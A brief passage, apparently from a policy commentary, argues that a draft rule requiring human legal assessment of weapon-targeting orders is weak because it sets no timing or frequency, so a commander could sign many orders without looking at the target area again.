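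A commander could still sign ten such orders in a minute. The draft provides for a human assessment of the legal obligations but does not specify when or how often this must happen. Unless each new order requires someone to look at the target area again, the count only affects how many orders the commander has to sign.
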